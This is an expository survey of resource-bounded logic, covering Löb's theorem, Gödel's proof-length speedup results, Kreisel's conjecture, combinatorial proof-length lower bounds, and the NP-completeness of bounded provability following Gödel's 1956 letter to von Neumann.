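# Resource-bounded logic: proof length, speedup theorems and bounded versions of Löb's theorem

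## Provability, Löb's theorem and ways to measure a proof

Resource-bounded logic studies what formal theories can prove when proof length or computation time is limited. It lies between mathematical logic and computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. The most famous theorems about provability, Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931 and Martin Löb's theorem of 1955, concern only whether a proof exists, however long it is. Gödel was also the first to study the lengths of proofs, in a single short paper of 1936 (Buss 2021, *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*).

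People and computers have limited memory and time, so it is not obvious what a theorem about proofs of any length implies for them. When proofs must be short, the same obstacles may remain, they may disappear, or new ones may appear. To find out, we first need the theorems and a way to measure a proof.

### Theories and coded proofs

A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of inference. An algorithm must be able to decide whether a formula is an axiom and whether a step follows a rule. A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. The most common rule, modus ponens, lets us infer ψ from φ and φ → ψ ("if φ, then ψ"). A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so "theory" means a consistent theory unless stated otherwise.

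The standard example is Peano Arithmetic (PA), a theory of the natural numbers. Its language has a symbol for zero, a successor symbol S (so that S0 is 1 and SS0 is 2), addition, multiplication and equality. Seven axioms about these form a weak theory, Robinson arithmetic or Q. PA adds induction to Q, in the form of one axiom for each formula φ(x):

φ(0) ∧ ∀x[φ(x) → φ(Sx)] → ∀x φ(x)

For each formula φ, PA has an induction axiom: if φ holds of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, then φ holds of every number. PA therefore has infinitely many axioms, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* points out, checking whether a sentence is one of them is a routine mechanical task.

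The formulas of PA are only about numbers. Gödel made them about proofs as well by giving every formula and every proof a code number. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering*, Panu Raatikainen works through one such scheme. The symbol "0" gets the number 1 and "=" gets 5, so the formula "0 = 0" becomes the sequence 1, 5, 1. Using these as exponents of the first three primes gives the formula's code, 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430. Every number has only one prime factorisation, so anyone can recover the formula from its code. A proof is a sequence of formulas, so the same method can code it too.

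Checking a proof is mechanical, so an algorithm can decide whether the number n codes a proof of the formula with code m. PA proves every true statement of this form and refutes every false one. The sentence □φ is "some number codes a proof of φ", with φ referred to by its code number. If φ has a proof, PA proves □φ by exhibiting that proof's code. If φ has no proof, checking finitely many numbers cannot rule out a proof with a larger code, and PA may be unable to refute □φ.

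### The derivability conditions and the diagonal lemma

Let T be PA or a stronger theory. Three facts about the box do most of the work in what follows. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays published a more awkward set in 1939, and Löb gave these "derivability conditions" their present form:

- **D1.** If T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- **D2.** T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- **D3.** T proves □φ → □□φ.

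The textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* explains why they hold for PA. D1 is the point just made about exhibiting a code. For D2, take a proof of φ → ψ, append a proof of φ, and add ψ as the last line by modus ponens. D3 is harder because it requires carrying out D1 inside PA, which has to prove that if any sentence has a proof, then the fact that it has one also has a proof. The details fill about a dozen tedious pages.

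They are also tedious to check by computer. *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Rocq* (Bailitis, Kirst and Forster, 2025) lists six computer-checked proofs of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem but only one earlier one of the second, whose usual proof needs D3.

The remaining ingredient is the diagonal lemma. For every formula A(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence δ such that T proves

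δ ↔ A(code of δ)

The proof, which Raatikainen gives in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma*, substitutes a formula's own code into the formula. Replacing a formula's variable with a numeral is a mechanical operation, so arithmetic can express it. Let B(x) be the formula "putting the numeral for x into the formula with code x gives a result whose code has property A". Let b be the code of B(x), and let δ be the sentence B(b). Then δ states that putting the numeral for b into the formula with code b gives a sentence whose code has property A. The formula with code b is B(x), so the resulting sentence is δ itself. T can verify this calculation, which gives the equivalence.

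The lemma guarantees that the two sides have the same truth value, but not the same meaning. Logicians often describe δ as a sentence that says of itself that it has property A, but that description is stronger than what the lemma guarantees.

### The two incompleteness theorems

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem states that every consistent theory T containing Q neither proves nor refutes some sentence of its language. Applying the diagonal lemma to "x has no proof in T" gives such a sentence, a γ for which T proves γ ↔ ¬□γ. If T proved γ, it would prove □γ by D1 and ¬□γ by the equivalence, so it would be inconsistent. Hence T does not prove γ. To show that T does not refute γ either, Gödel needed a somewhat stronger assumption than consistency. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser showed that consistency is enough if γ is replaced by a modified sentence.

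The theorem's undecided sentence depends on the theory. If γ is added to T as a new axiom, the enlarged theory proves γ immediately but has a different undecided sentence.

Let ⊥ be a fixed false sentence such as 0 = 1, so that ¬□⊥ expresses that T is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent theory satisfying D1 to D3 does not prove ¬□⊥. This ended Hilbert's hope of proving set theory consistent within a much weaker and safer theory, because if set theory cannot prove its own consistency, no part of it can either.

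### Löb's theorem

Gödel's sentence γ is equivalent to its own unprovability. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence equivalent to its own provability is provable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* calls the question "deceptively simple". Löb answered it in 1955 with a much more general result.

**Löb's theorem.** If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

The sentence □φ → φ states that if φ has a proof, then φ is true. Anyone who trusts PA will accept it for every φ, but PA proves it only when PA already proves φ, in which case it follows trivially. Henkin's sentence is therefore provable, since the equivalence that defines it includes □φ → φ as one direction.

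The proof of Löb's theorem adapts Haskell Curry's paradox. Consider the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose it is true. Then the conditional holds and its condition is met, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that if the sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists, which is what the sentence states. The sentence is therefore true, and Santa Claus exists. Löb's argument replaces "true" with "provable". Arithmetic can define provability for its own sentences, though not truth, and the assumption □φ → φ supplies the one property of truth that the argument needs.

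So assume that T proves □φ → φ. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence λ that T proves equivalent to □λ → φ. Each line below is a theorem of T.

1. λ ↔ (□λ → φ) — diagonal lemma
2. λ → (□λ → φ) — from 1
3. □(λ → (□λ → φ)) — from 2 by D1
4. □λ → □(□λ → φ) — from 3 by D2
5. □λ → (□□λ → □φ) — from 4 by D2
6. □λ → □□λ — D3
7. □λ → □φ — from 5 and 6
8. □φ → φ — the assumption
9. □λ → φ — from 7 and 8
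10. λ — from 1 and 9
11. □λ — from 10 by D1
12. φ — from 9 and 11

The second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem when φ is ⊥. A theory that proved its own consistency, ¬□⊥, would also prove □⊥ → ⊥, which is equivalent in propositional logic. By Löb's theorem it would then prove ⊥, and so would be inconsistent.

### Lines, symbols and numerals

Nothing in those twelve lines depends on how long any proof is. A proof's length can be measured in lines or in symbols. A proof has at least as many symbols as lines, and it can have far more. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) counts symbols because a three-line proof is not short in any useful sense if its first line would not fit on any physical computer.

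How much larger is a question about growth rates, and three terms recur in the answers.

A quantity grows polynomially in n if it is at most a constant times some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Complexity theorists commonly equate feasible computation with computation in polynomial time.

A quantity with n in the exponent, such as 2ⁿ, grows exponentially. The value of 2ⁿ doubles each time n increases by one, and at n = 100 it has 31 digits.

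The notation f(n) = O(g(n)), read "big-O of g", means that from some n onwards f(n) is at most a fixed multiple of g(n). For example, 3n² + 50n is O(n²). The notation does not specify the multiple, which may be large.

*The Number of Proof Lines and the Size of Proofs in First Order Logic*, by Krajíček and Pudlák, shows that in pure logic without function symbols, a theorem of m symbols with a proof of k lines also has a proof of at most 2^(m+O(k)) symbols. With function symbols such as + and ×, a single line can contain a very large term, so their bound becomes a tower of exponentials 2^(2^(2^…)) whose height grows in proportion to k + m. They left open whether a tower of fixed height would be enough.

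*The Lengths of Proofs* (Pudlak, 1998) cites Buss's 1991 theorem that, for one standard type of calculus, no algorithm decides, given a statement and a number n, whether the statement has a proof of at most n lines. It also discusses Georg Kreisel's conjecture that if, for some fixed k, PA proves each of φ(0), φ(S0), φ(SS0) and so on in at most k lines, then PA proves ∀x φ(x). Logicians have proved this for finitely axiomatised fragments of arithmetic, but Buss still treated the full conjecture as unproved in 2021. The question does not arise if one counts symbols instead of lines, because the numerals alone soon exceed any fixed k.

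From here on, length means the number of symbols. It still depends on the choice of axioms, since adding a long theorem as an axiom shortens its proof to one line. The choice among the usual logical calculi matters less. Pudlak notes that the most common ones translate into one another with only a polynomial increase in length, so it is natural to disregard polynomial differences.

The length of a numeral depends heavily on the notation. In PA's basic notation, 1,000,000 is a 0 with a million S's in front of it, for a total of 1,000,001 symbols. In binary it is 11110100001001000000, which has 20 digits. PA has no binary digits, but Pudlak builds the same number from sums and doublings, a₀ + 2·(a₁ + 2·(a₂ + …)), where each aᵢ is 0 or 1. This term takes fewer than 250 symbols when written out in full with 0, S, +, × and brackets. In general, the unary numeral for n has length n + 1 and the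 binary one has length O(log n).

Codes for proofs also need to be chosen with care. If the prime-power scheme codes a proof as the sequence of the codes of its lines, the one-line proof "0 = 0" has the code 2²⁴³⁰, which is 732 decimal digits long, although the proof has only three symbols. Pudlak instead writes the text as a string of zeros and ones and turns that string into a number with about as many binary digits.

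### Proofs of at most k symbols

With these conventions, we write □_k φ for the sentence "some number codes a proof of φ, and that proof has at most k symbols". Binary matters because the numeral for k is part of the sentence. In unary, □_k φ would itself have more than k symbols, and so would every proof of it.

Because of the subscript, a machine can decide whether the sentence is true for any fixed k and φ. If the alphabet has 16 symbols, there are fewer than 2 × 16^k texts of at most k symbols, so the machine can list them all and check whether each is a proof of φ. In a 1956 letter that Buss quotes, Gödel called it obvious that a machine can do this.

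PA can reproduce the search. If one of the texts is a proof of φ, PA proves □_k φ by exhibiting it. If none is, PA proves that every text of at most k symbols has a code below a certain number, checks that none of the finitely many candidates is a proof of φ, and so proves ¬□_k φ. PA therefore decides □_k φ in either case, whereas it leaves □⊥ undecided.

PA settles the question, but this does not tell us how long the proof or refutation must be. For k = 100 the list contains more than 10^120 texts, and a refutation that checked them one by one would be even longer. When φ does have a proof of at most k symbols, Pudlak shows that □_k φ has a proof of length polynomial in k, even in the weak theory Q, because it is enough to write down the proof of φ and check it. When φ has no proof that short, there is nothing to write down, and whether □_k φ has a refutation much shorter than the full list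 depends on φ and on the theory.

The same issue affects Löb's theorem once its boxes carry subscripts. Lines 3 and 11 of the proof use D1, and the subscript there must be at least the length of the T-proof just obtained. Lines 4 and 5 use D2, which joins two proofs, so their lengths add up. Line 6 uses D3, so its subscript must be large enough for a proof that another proof exists. Line 8 applies the assumption, which now covers only proofs of φ up to some fixed length, so the total length accumulated in lines 3 to 6 must stay within that limit. How much length does each step add, and how large must the limit be for the argument to go through?

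## 1936: Gödel's theorem that stronger theories have shorter proofs

Adding an axiom to a theory lets it prove new theorems and also shortens the proofs of some theorems it could already prove. In 1936 Gödel announced that no computable function bounds this shortening. His two-page note, "Über die Länge von Beweisen" ("On the length of proofs"), compares theories of arithmetic of different orders. First-order arithmetic is PA, whose variables stand for numbers. Second-order arithmetic adds variables for sets of numbers, third-order arithmetic adds variables for sets of those sets, and so on.

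Gödel claimed that for every order i and every computable function f, some theorem of order-i arithmetic has a proof of length k in order-(i+1) arithmetic but no proof of length f(k) or less in order-i arithmetic.

The function f can be any computable function, such as 2^k or a tower of k exponentials. Gödel measured the length of proofs in lines and never supplied a proof of the theorem. According to Buss, Andrzej Mostowski proved the claim for length in symbols in 1952, as did Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski (1971) in *Abbreviating proofs by adding new axioms*. Buss (1994) gave the first publicly known proof for length in lines, with addition and multiplication written in the usual way, in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*.

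How large a speedup can be depends on whether proof length is counted in symbols or in lines. Only finitely many proofs in the stronger theory have at most k symbols. Some finite number of symbols is therefore enough to prove, in the weaker theory, all of the resulting theorems that are provable there, though no program can compute the smallest such number from k. Infinitely many proofs can have k lines, because a line can hold a formula of any size, so speedup in lines can be infinite. In that case, the stronger theory proves every sentence in some family in at most k lines, while the weaker theory also proves each sentence but no fixed number of lines is enough for all of them.

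### A sentence about its own proofs

The easiest way to see speedup in symbols is to adapt Gödel's undecided sentence. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence ρ for which PA proves

ρ ↔ "no PA proof of ρ has fewer than 10^100 symbols"

Suppose ρ had a PA proof with fewer than 10^100 symbols. That proof can be checked line by line within PA, so PA would prove that ρ has a proof below the limit. By the equivalence, PA would then also prove ¬ρ. PA is consistent, so it cannot prove both ρ and ¬ρ, and therefore no such proof exists. The right-hand side of the equivalence is then true, and so is ρ.

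Gödel's original sentence γ is true for the same reason, but PA cannot prove it. PA can prove ρ by the exhaustive search that decides any sentence □_k φ, but that proof has to rule out more than 10^(10^100) texts. In 1986 Pudlák published a better method, which gives a proof whose length is polynomial in 10^100. No PA proof of ρ can have fewer than 10^100 symbols, because ρ is true.

Suppose we add the consistency statement ¬□⊥ to PA as an axiom. The argument two paragraphs back used only PA's consistency and its ability to check proofs, so it also works in the enlarged theory. If ρ had a PA proof below the limit, PA would prove that fact, hence ¬ρ, hence a contradiction, which the new axiom rules out. This proof includes the long verification that PA can check proofs, but 10^100 appears in it only as a numeral. The numeral has 333 binary digits and takes a few thousand symbols to write out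 with sums and doublings. Doubling the number of digits would square the limit in ρ, and so square the lower bound on the length of a PA proof, while the proof in the enlarged theory would grow by little more than the extra digits.

PA also has a short proof of □ρ, the statement that PA proves ρ. Either PA is inconsistent and proves everything, or it is consistent and the search through all shorter texts succeeds, which yields a proof of ρ. Pudlak uses this argument for statements about finite consistency. Since PA has no short proof of ρ, it has no short proof of □ρ → ρ either, because modus ponens would combine that with the short proof of □ρ to give a short proof of ρ. Löb's theorem says that PA cannot prove □φ → φ unless it proves φ. Here PA proves both □ρ → ρ and ρ, and their shortest proofs are about equally long.

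### Any new axiom will do

The axiom ¬□⊥ was convenient for ρ, but Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski showed that almost any other axiom also gives enormous speedup. A theory is undecidable if no algorithm determines, for every sentence, whether the theory proves it.

**Theorem (Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski).** If T + ¬α is undecidable, then for every computable function f, some theorem of T has a proof of n symbols in T + α but no proof of at most f(n) symbols in T.

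Pudlak gives a short proof. Suppose some computable function f were a counterexample, so that every theorem of T with an n-symbol proof in T + α had a proof of at most f(n) symbols in T. We may assume f never decreases. Take any sentence ψ.

1. T + ¬α proves ψ exactly when T proves α ∨ ψ ("α or ψ").
2. Whatever ψ is, T + α has a short proof of α ∨ ψ. Write down the axiom α and infer α ∨ ψ from it. The length of this proof is at most some number m that we can compute from α and ψ.
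3. If T proves α ∨ ψ at all, then by the supposition it has a proof of at most f(m) symbols.
4. A machine can compute f(m), list every text of at most f(m) symbols, and check whether one of them is a proof of α ∨ ψ in T. If it finds one, T + ¬α proves ψ. Otherwise T + ¬α does not prove ψ.

The machine would decide T + ¬α, which is impossible, so f does not exist.

The condition on α holds whenever T contains Robinson arithmetic Q and does not already prove α. T + ¬α is then consistent, and every consistent theory that contains Q is undecidable. Adding any such α to T therefore gives speedup beyond all computable bounds. Gödel's claim, with length measured in symbols, is a special case, because arithmetic of order i+1 proves the consistency of order-i arithmetic, which order-i arithmetic does not prove.

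The new axiom can shorten proofs even if it is false. By the second incompleteness theorem, PA remains consistent when we add the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". The enlarged theory shortens proofs of PA's theorems just as much, so a large speedup is no evidence that the new axiom is true.

The theorem is less informative about which proofs become shorter. Its sentences have the form α ∨ ψ, and the argument shows only that some ψ works. Pudlak finds such results "rather disturbing" for another reason. One hope is that studying proof length will explain why mathematicians have failed to settle questions such as P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time can also be solved in polynomial time. Suppose someone showed that P ≠ NP has no proof of manageable length in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), the usual foundation of mathematics.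 Most mathematicians would also accept the statement that ZF is consistent, and a manageable proof might still exist in ZF plus that statement. The result would then not explain why they have failed to find one.

### Gödel's claim for lines, and Kreisel's conjecture

Step 4 of the argument fails if we count lines, because a machine cannot finish listing the infinitely many texts with a given number of lines. Line counts are also uninformative unless we restrict the axioms. Buss's *Bounded Arithmetic, Proof Complexity and Two Papers of Parikh* describes an axiomatisation of PA, based on a trick of William Craig's, in which every theorem has a proof with the same small number of lines. For each theorem A with a proof coded by k, it has the axiom "A, and k = k". A machine can recognise this axiom by checking the proof that k codes, and A follows from it in a few lines. Results about lines therefore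 require a schematic theory, one whose axioms and rules all come from finitely many patterns, as PA's induction axioms do.

Rohit Parikh obtained the first result of this kind in 1973, for PA and second-order arithmetic. He replaced the function symbols + and × with relation symbols, so every term is 0 or a variable with some number of S's in front. His main theorem confirms Kreisel's conjecture for this version of PA: if there is a fixed k such that every instance of φ can be proved in at most k lines, then PA proves ∀x φ(x).

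Parikh's proof uses skeletons. A skeleton records which rule produces each line of a proof, and from which earlier lines, but leaves out the formulas. Only finitely many skeletons have at most k lines. The unknown terms in each skeleton reduce to unknown numbers of S's, subject to equations such as a = b + 3 or a + b = c. So the statement that φ(n) has a proof of at most k lines is equivalent to a formula about addition alone. The theory of addition, Presburger arithmetic, proves or refutes every sentence in its language, so if the formula holds for every n, PA proves that it does. The skeletons also limit how complex the formulas in these proofs need to be, and PA can prove that theorems with proofs of limited complexity are true. Therefore PA proves ∀x φ(x).

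Speedup follows from Parikh's theorem. Second-order arithmetic proves that PA is consistent, and by substituting n into this result, it proves "no PA proof of size at most n ends in 0 = 1" in the same number of lines for every n. PA cannot prove all these instances within any fixed number of lines, because by Parikh's theorem it would then prove its own consistency.

With + and × as function symbols, terms can branch, and the equations between unknown terms no longer reduce to addition. Warren Goldfarb proved that it is undecidable in general whether such equations have a solution. Kreisel's conjecture can then no longer be used as a theorem, and the consistency statements do not seem to be enough. Buss instead used sentences φ₁, φ₂, …, each asserting that it has no proof with few lines in order-i arithmetic. By a theorem of Matiyasevich, Robinson, Davis and Putnam, such sentences can be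 written as statements that a particular polynomial equation has no solution. In that form, order-(i+1) arithmetic proves all of them within one fixed number of lines, while their proofs in order-i arithmetic require more and more lines. Buss also gave a second proof without self-reference, loosely based on a method of Richard Statman's. Statman and Buss proved a more general theorem, parallel to Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's, that adding any undecided sentence to a theory with finitely many axiom schemes gives infinite speedup in lines.

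Pudlak sketches why Kreisel's conjecture holds for theories with finitely many axioms, even with + and ×. In such a theory, one can rewrite a k-line proof of φ(S…S0) without the cut rule, so that its size depends only on φ and k. If the numeral has more S's than that size allows, the proof cannot use the whole numeral, and a variable y can replace the unused part. This gives a proof of φ(S…Sy), which covers all sufficiently large numbers, and the theory can check the finitely many small ones separately. The conjecture is still open for full PA, where nobody has found a way to bound the terms like this. Baaz and Pudlak did so in 1993 for a fragment with induction for existential formulas only. *Theories very close to PA where Kreisel's conjecture is false* (Hrubeš, 2007) gives counterexamples showing that small changes to the theory can make the conjecture fail.

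Buss lists a related open problem, which is to determine how many lines PA needs to prove that no PA proof of at most n lines ends in a contradiction. The natural analogue of the result for symbols would be a lower bound of n^ε for some fixed ε > 0, but this bound fails for some versions of PA, for instance if every true equation giving the sum or product of two numerals is an axiom.

### Trees and colourings

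The sentences so far are artificial, since logicians built them to be hard to prove. Harvey Friedman looked for examples in ordinary combinatorics. Kruskal's theorem states that in any infinite sequence of finite trees, some tree embeds in a later one. The embedding must preserve closest common ancestors and, if the vertices have labels from a finite set, the labels too. Friedman (2006), in *a very exciting claim 1*, states this finite consequence:

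There is an n such that, in any sequence of trees T₁, …, Tₙ with vertices labelled from 1 to 6, where each Tᵢ has at most i vertices, some tree embeds in a later one.

Very weak theories can prove this by naming a suitable n and checking all the sequences of n trees. But Friedman showed that every proof in Π¹₂-TI₀, a fairly strong part of second-order arithmetic, has at least 2^[1000] symbols, an exponential tower of a thousand 2's. A tower of just five 2's has 19,729 digits. The proof that checks all the sequences is even longer, because the smallest suitable n is much larger than 2^[1000].

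Friedman (1998), in *length of proofs*, outlines a short proof in a stronger theory. The proof establishes Kruskal's theorem for infinite sequences in the usual way, derives the finite form for every number of labels, and sets that number to 6. The lower bound is so large that the details of the proof system hardly matter. A different convention for abbreviations, for example, might reduce the tower from 1,000 to 998. Friedman did not publish a general treatment, but Rick Smith wrote up this example in 1985. In *271:Clarification of Smith Article*, Friedman sketches an even larger lower bound for the three-label case when proofs are restricted to a weaker theory, ATR.

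Similar gaps appear inside PA, between levels of induction. Σₙ-induction allows induction only for formulas that begin with n alternating groups of quantifiers, the first of them existential. The standard example is the Paris–Harrington principle, a strengthening of Ramsey's theorem. Colour every n-element subset of {0, …, N−1} with one of k colours. The principle states that for all k, m and n, if N is large enough, there is a set H with these properties:

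- all n-element subsets of H have the same colour;
- H has at least m elements;
- H has at least as many elements as its smallest member.

Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington proved that the principle is true but that PA does not prove it. Even Q proves each instance with fixed k, m and n, since a proof can exhibit a suitable N. Freund (2016), in *Proof Lengths for Instances of the Paris-Harrington Principle*, asked how much induction a reasonable proof needs. With Σₙ₋₁-induction, a uniform construction gives natural, fairly short proofs of the instances for n-element subsets. With only Σₙ₋₂-induction, the proofs become enormous. If m = n + 1 and the number of colours is e(n), for a suitable and comparatively slow-growing function e, then every such proof has a code of at least F(n − 3) once n is large enough. The function F, usually written F_ε₀, is computable and eventually exceeds every function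 that PA proves has a value for every input.

The reason is easiest to see for a fixed level of induction. PA proves that whenever Σ₅-induction, for example, proves that some N exists, one does exist. A program can therefore take such a proof and search for N, and PA proves that the search always ends. So the smallest N is at most g(p), where p is the code of the proof and g is a function that PA proves total. But the smallest N in the Paris–Harrington principle eventually exceeds every function of n that PA proves total. So p must also eventually exceed every such function, because otherwise g(p) would be too small to bound N. To let the level of induction rise with n, Freund used a modified notion of proof in which complex induction axioms add drastically more to a proof's length.

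Friedman's lower bound concerns one specific sentence, whereas Freund's holds only from some unspecified n onward, and that n may be too large to matter in practice. However, Freund's result does not depend on how one codes proofs. If the available induction is one level weaker still, eight colours are enough for every n. It is an open question whether a fixed number of colours is enough for Σₙ₋₂-induction.

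### Speedup without incompleteness

A theory can shorten proofs without proving anything new in the old language. Gödel–Bernays set theory proves the same sentences about sets as ZF, but some of its proofs are vastly shorter. Not every such extension shortens proofs this much. Fischer (2014), in *Truth and Speed-Up*, considers adding a truth predicate to PA. If the new axioms only state, for each arithmetical sentence φ separately, that φ is true exactly when φ, proofs shrink at most polynomially. Some theories with general axioms for how the truth of a compound sentence depends on its parts shorten some proofs by more than any fixed tower of exponentials.

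PA and ZF are both incomplete, but speedup is not a by-product of incompleteness, because it also occurs in Presburger arithmetic, the theory of the natural numbers with addition but no multiplication. This theory is complete and decidable, so Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's theorem does not apply to it. *Speedups for elementary geometry and Presburger arithmetic* (Pakhomov 2020) compares two ways to axiomatise it. Both start from simple facts about addition and order. One adds induction, as in PA. The other adds an axiom for each divisor p, stating that every number leaves a remainder of 0, 1, … or p − 1 on division by p. In the later version, *Speedup for Presburger Arithmetic* (Daoud and Pakhomov 2025), p ranges over the primes only.

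Both systems prove exactly the true sentences about addition. But there is an ε > 0 such that, for arbitrarily large x, some sentence has a proof of x symbols by induction but needs at least 2^(2^(x^ε)) symbols to prove from the remainder axioms.

The sentences Dₙ show this. Each Dₙ states that every number can be divided, with remainder, by every nonzero y up to about 2^(2^n). To express Dₙ without a multiplication sign, Daoud and Pakhomov build a formula for x × y in n stages. Every y in one stage's range equals ab + c for some a, b and c in the previous stage's range, so each stage roughly squares the range. Written naively, each stage would contain several copies of the previous one, and the formula would grow exponentially. A logical rewriting needs only one copy, which keeps the length of Dₙ polynomial in n.

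Induction gives a short proof of Dₙ. Zero divided by y gives quotient 0 and remainder 0. If x has quotient q and remainder r, then x + 1 has quotient q and remainder r + 1, unless r + 1 equals y, in which case the quotient is q + 1 and the remainder is 0. A proof from the remainder axioms must be much longer. For a given prime p, Daoud and Pakhomov extend the natural numbers with certain polynomials in X. The coefficients may be fractions, but their denominators can have only prime factors below p. Every element can then be divided with remainder by each prime below p, but X cannot be divided by p because X/p is missing. A proof of Dₙ from the remainder axioms must therefore use one for a prime of at least 2^(2^(n−1)), and that axiom lists every possible remainder. For n = 10, it has more than 10^154 symbols.

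Elementary geometry shows the same double exponential speedup. Coordinates translate it into the theory of the real numbers with addition and multiplication, which is also decidable. Alfred Tarski's axioms include a continuity scheme, which says that every bounded set of points definable by a formula on a ray has a least upper bound. The alternative axioms state, for each odd degree separately, that every polynomial of that degree has a root. Pakhomov considers the statement that 2 has a y-th root for every y below 2^(2^n). With the continuity scheme, it has a proof whose length in symbols is polynomial in n, while a proof from the alternative axioms needs the axiom for some degree of at least 2^(2^(n−1)).

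Decidability does limit the speedup. For Presburger arithmetic, Pakhomov notes that every true sentence has a proof from the remainder axioms whose length is at most triple exponential in a polynomial of the sentence's length, so no speedup over these axioms can exceed that bound. In *Speedups for Presburger Arithmetic and Real Closed Fields*, Daoud and Pakhomov contrast this with the known examples among theories that can express both addition and multiplication of natural numbers, where proof lengths differ either polynomially or by at least a tower of exponentials of growing height.

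## 1956: Gödel's letter on the time needed to find a short proof

A theorem can have a short proof that is very hard to find. The speedup theorems concern only proof length, which depends on the theorem and the theory. The time needed to find a proof also depends on the search method.

Suppose a machine searches blindly through texts over an alphabet of 50 symbols, checking 10^18 of them per second. It would need about 300 million years to go through all 50^20 (about 9.5 × 10^33) texts of 20 symbols, and about 10^144 years for all 50^100 (about 7.9 × 10^169) texts of 100 symbols. Yet a proof of 100 symbols fits on two lines of print, and a computer can check it almost instantly. Each extra symbol multiplies the search by 50 but adds very little to the work of checking.

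### Gödel's question to von Neumann

On 20 March 1956 Gödel wrote to John von Neumann, a mathematician and pioneer of computing who had cancer and died the following year. Gödel asked how far a machine could improve on blind search. The letter came to light only around 1989. Urquhart (2010), in *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory*, says its question can be seen as the first formulation of P versus NP.

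In *Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann*, Gödel (1956) considers a machine that takes a formula F of first-order logic and a number n, and determines whether F has a proof of n symbols. Let t(n) be the number of steps the machine needs for the hardest F. Gödel asks how fast t(n) must grow for the best possible machine.

This time Gödel measured the length of a proof in symbols, not lines. If he had counted lines, there might be no machine that decides whether a formula has a proof of a given length. *The undecidability of k-provability* (Buss, 1991) shows that this question can be undecidable even for a fixed number of lines.

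Gödel stated that t(n) is at least cn for some constant c. He thought a machine that came close to this, with t(n) around cn or even cn², would have consequences "of the greatest significance". Although no algorithm can decide for every formula whether it has a proof of any length, a mathematician could choose an n larger than the length of any proof worth hoping for and run the machine. If it found nothing, there would be no point in thinking about the problem any longer. Machines could then do all of a mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing axioms. A proof of a billion symbols would fill about a thousand books, but if the search took n² steps, a computer performing 10^18 steps per second could determine in one second whether such a proof exists.

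Gödel considered this entirely possible. First, adapting the proof that the unlimited problem is undecidable seemed to give only the linear lower bound. Second, if blind search takes N steps, then n is proportional to log N, so quadratic time would mean reducing N steps to about (log N)². Mathematicians already knew of reductions that large, for example in calculating whether a number is a square modulo a prime. Gödel wondered whether testing a number for primality allowed a similar reduction. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena showed that it does, by finding a test that runs in time polynomial in the number of digits.

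### Why bounded provability is NP-complete

P contains the problems that a machine can solve in time polynomial in the length of the input. NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have certificates that a machine can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. A polynomial-time algorithm for any one NP-complete problem would therefore show that P = NP. The standard example of an NP-complete problem is satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some assignment of truth values makes a given formula true, where the formula is built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not".

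Consider the problem of deciding, given φ and k, whether PA has a proof of φ with at most k symbols. Here k is written in unary, as a row of k strokes, rather than in binary as in □_k φ. The input therefore has at least k symbols, so time polynomial in k is also polynomial in the length of the input.

The problem is in NP because the proof is a certificate that has at most k symbols and can be checked in polynomial time. This argument would fail if k were written in binary. The number 2^100 has only 101 binary digits, but a machine could not read a proof of 2^100 symbols in a reasonable time.

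To show that the problem is also NP-hard, it is enough to translate SAT into it. Replace each variable xᵢ by the equation xᵢ = 0, and put existential quantifiers in front. For example, (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ ¬x₂ becomes

∃x₁∃x₂[(x₁ = 0 ∨ x₂ = 0) ∧ ¬(x₂ = 0)]

Suppose some assignment makes the original formula true. PA can then prove the new sentence by substituting 0 for each true variable and S0 for each false one, verifying the result and adding the quantifiers. In the example, x₁ is 0 and x₂ is S0. For a formula of m symbols, the proof has at most p(m) symbols, where p is a fixed polynomial. If no assignment works, PA proves the negation of the new sentence. Since PA is consistent, it then has no proof of the sentence. So if we set k = p(m), PA has a proof of the new sentence with at most k symbols exactly when the original formula is satisfiable.

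The same idea works in pure first-order logic, with "P holds of xᵢ" in place of "xᵢ = 0" and the added assumption that P holds of something but not of everything. Buss (1995) proves in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II* that the problem is NP-complete even for propositional logic, which has no quantifiers. That case requires a different argument, because a formula without a proof of at most k symbols may still have a longer one.

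A fast machine for this yes-or-no question could also find the proofs. Deciding whether some proof of at most k symbols begins with a given text is also a problem in NP, so it translates into the original question. If the alphabet has 50 symbols, the machine can find a proof of 100 symbols with at most 5,000 questions by trying each symbol in first place, then in second place and so on.

Bounded provability is therefore in P if and only if P = NP. Even P = NP might not give Gödel what he hoped for, because the running time could be n^100 instead of n². The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow likewise notes that P = NP could hold with an algorithm too slow ever to use (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity, 2026). P versus NP was still open in December 2026, and Fortnow expects that P ≠ NP.

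### What Buss proved about the lower bound

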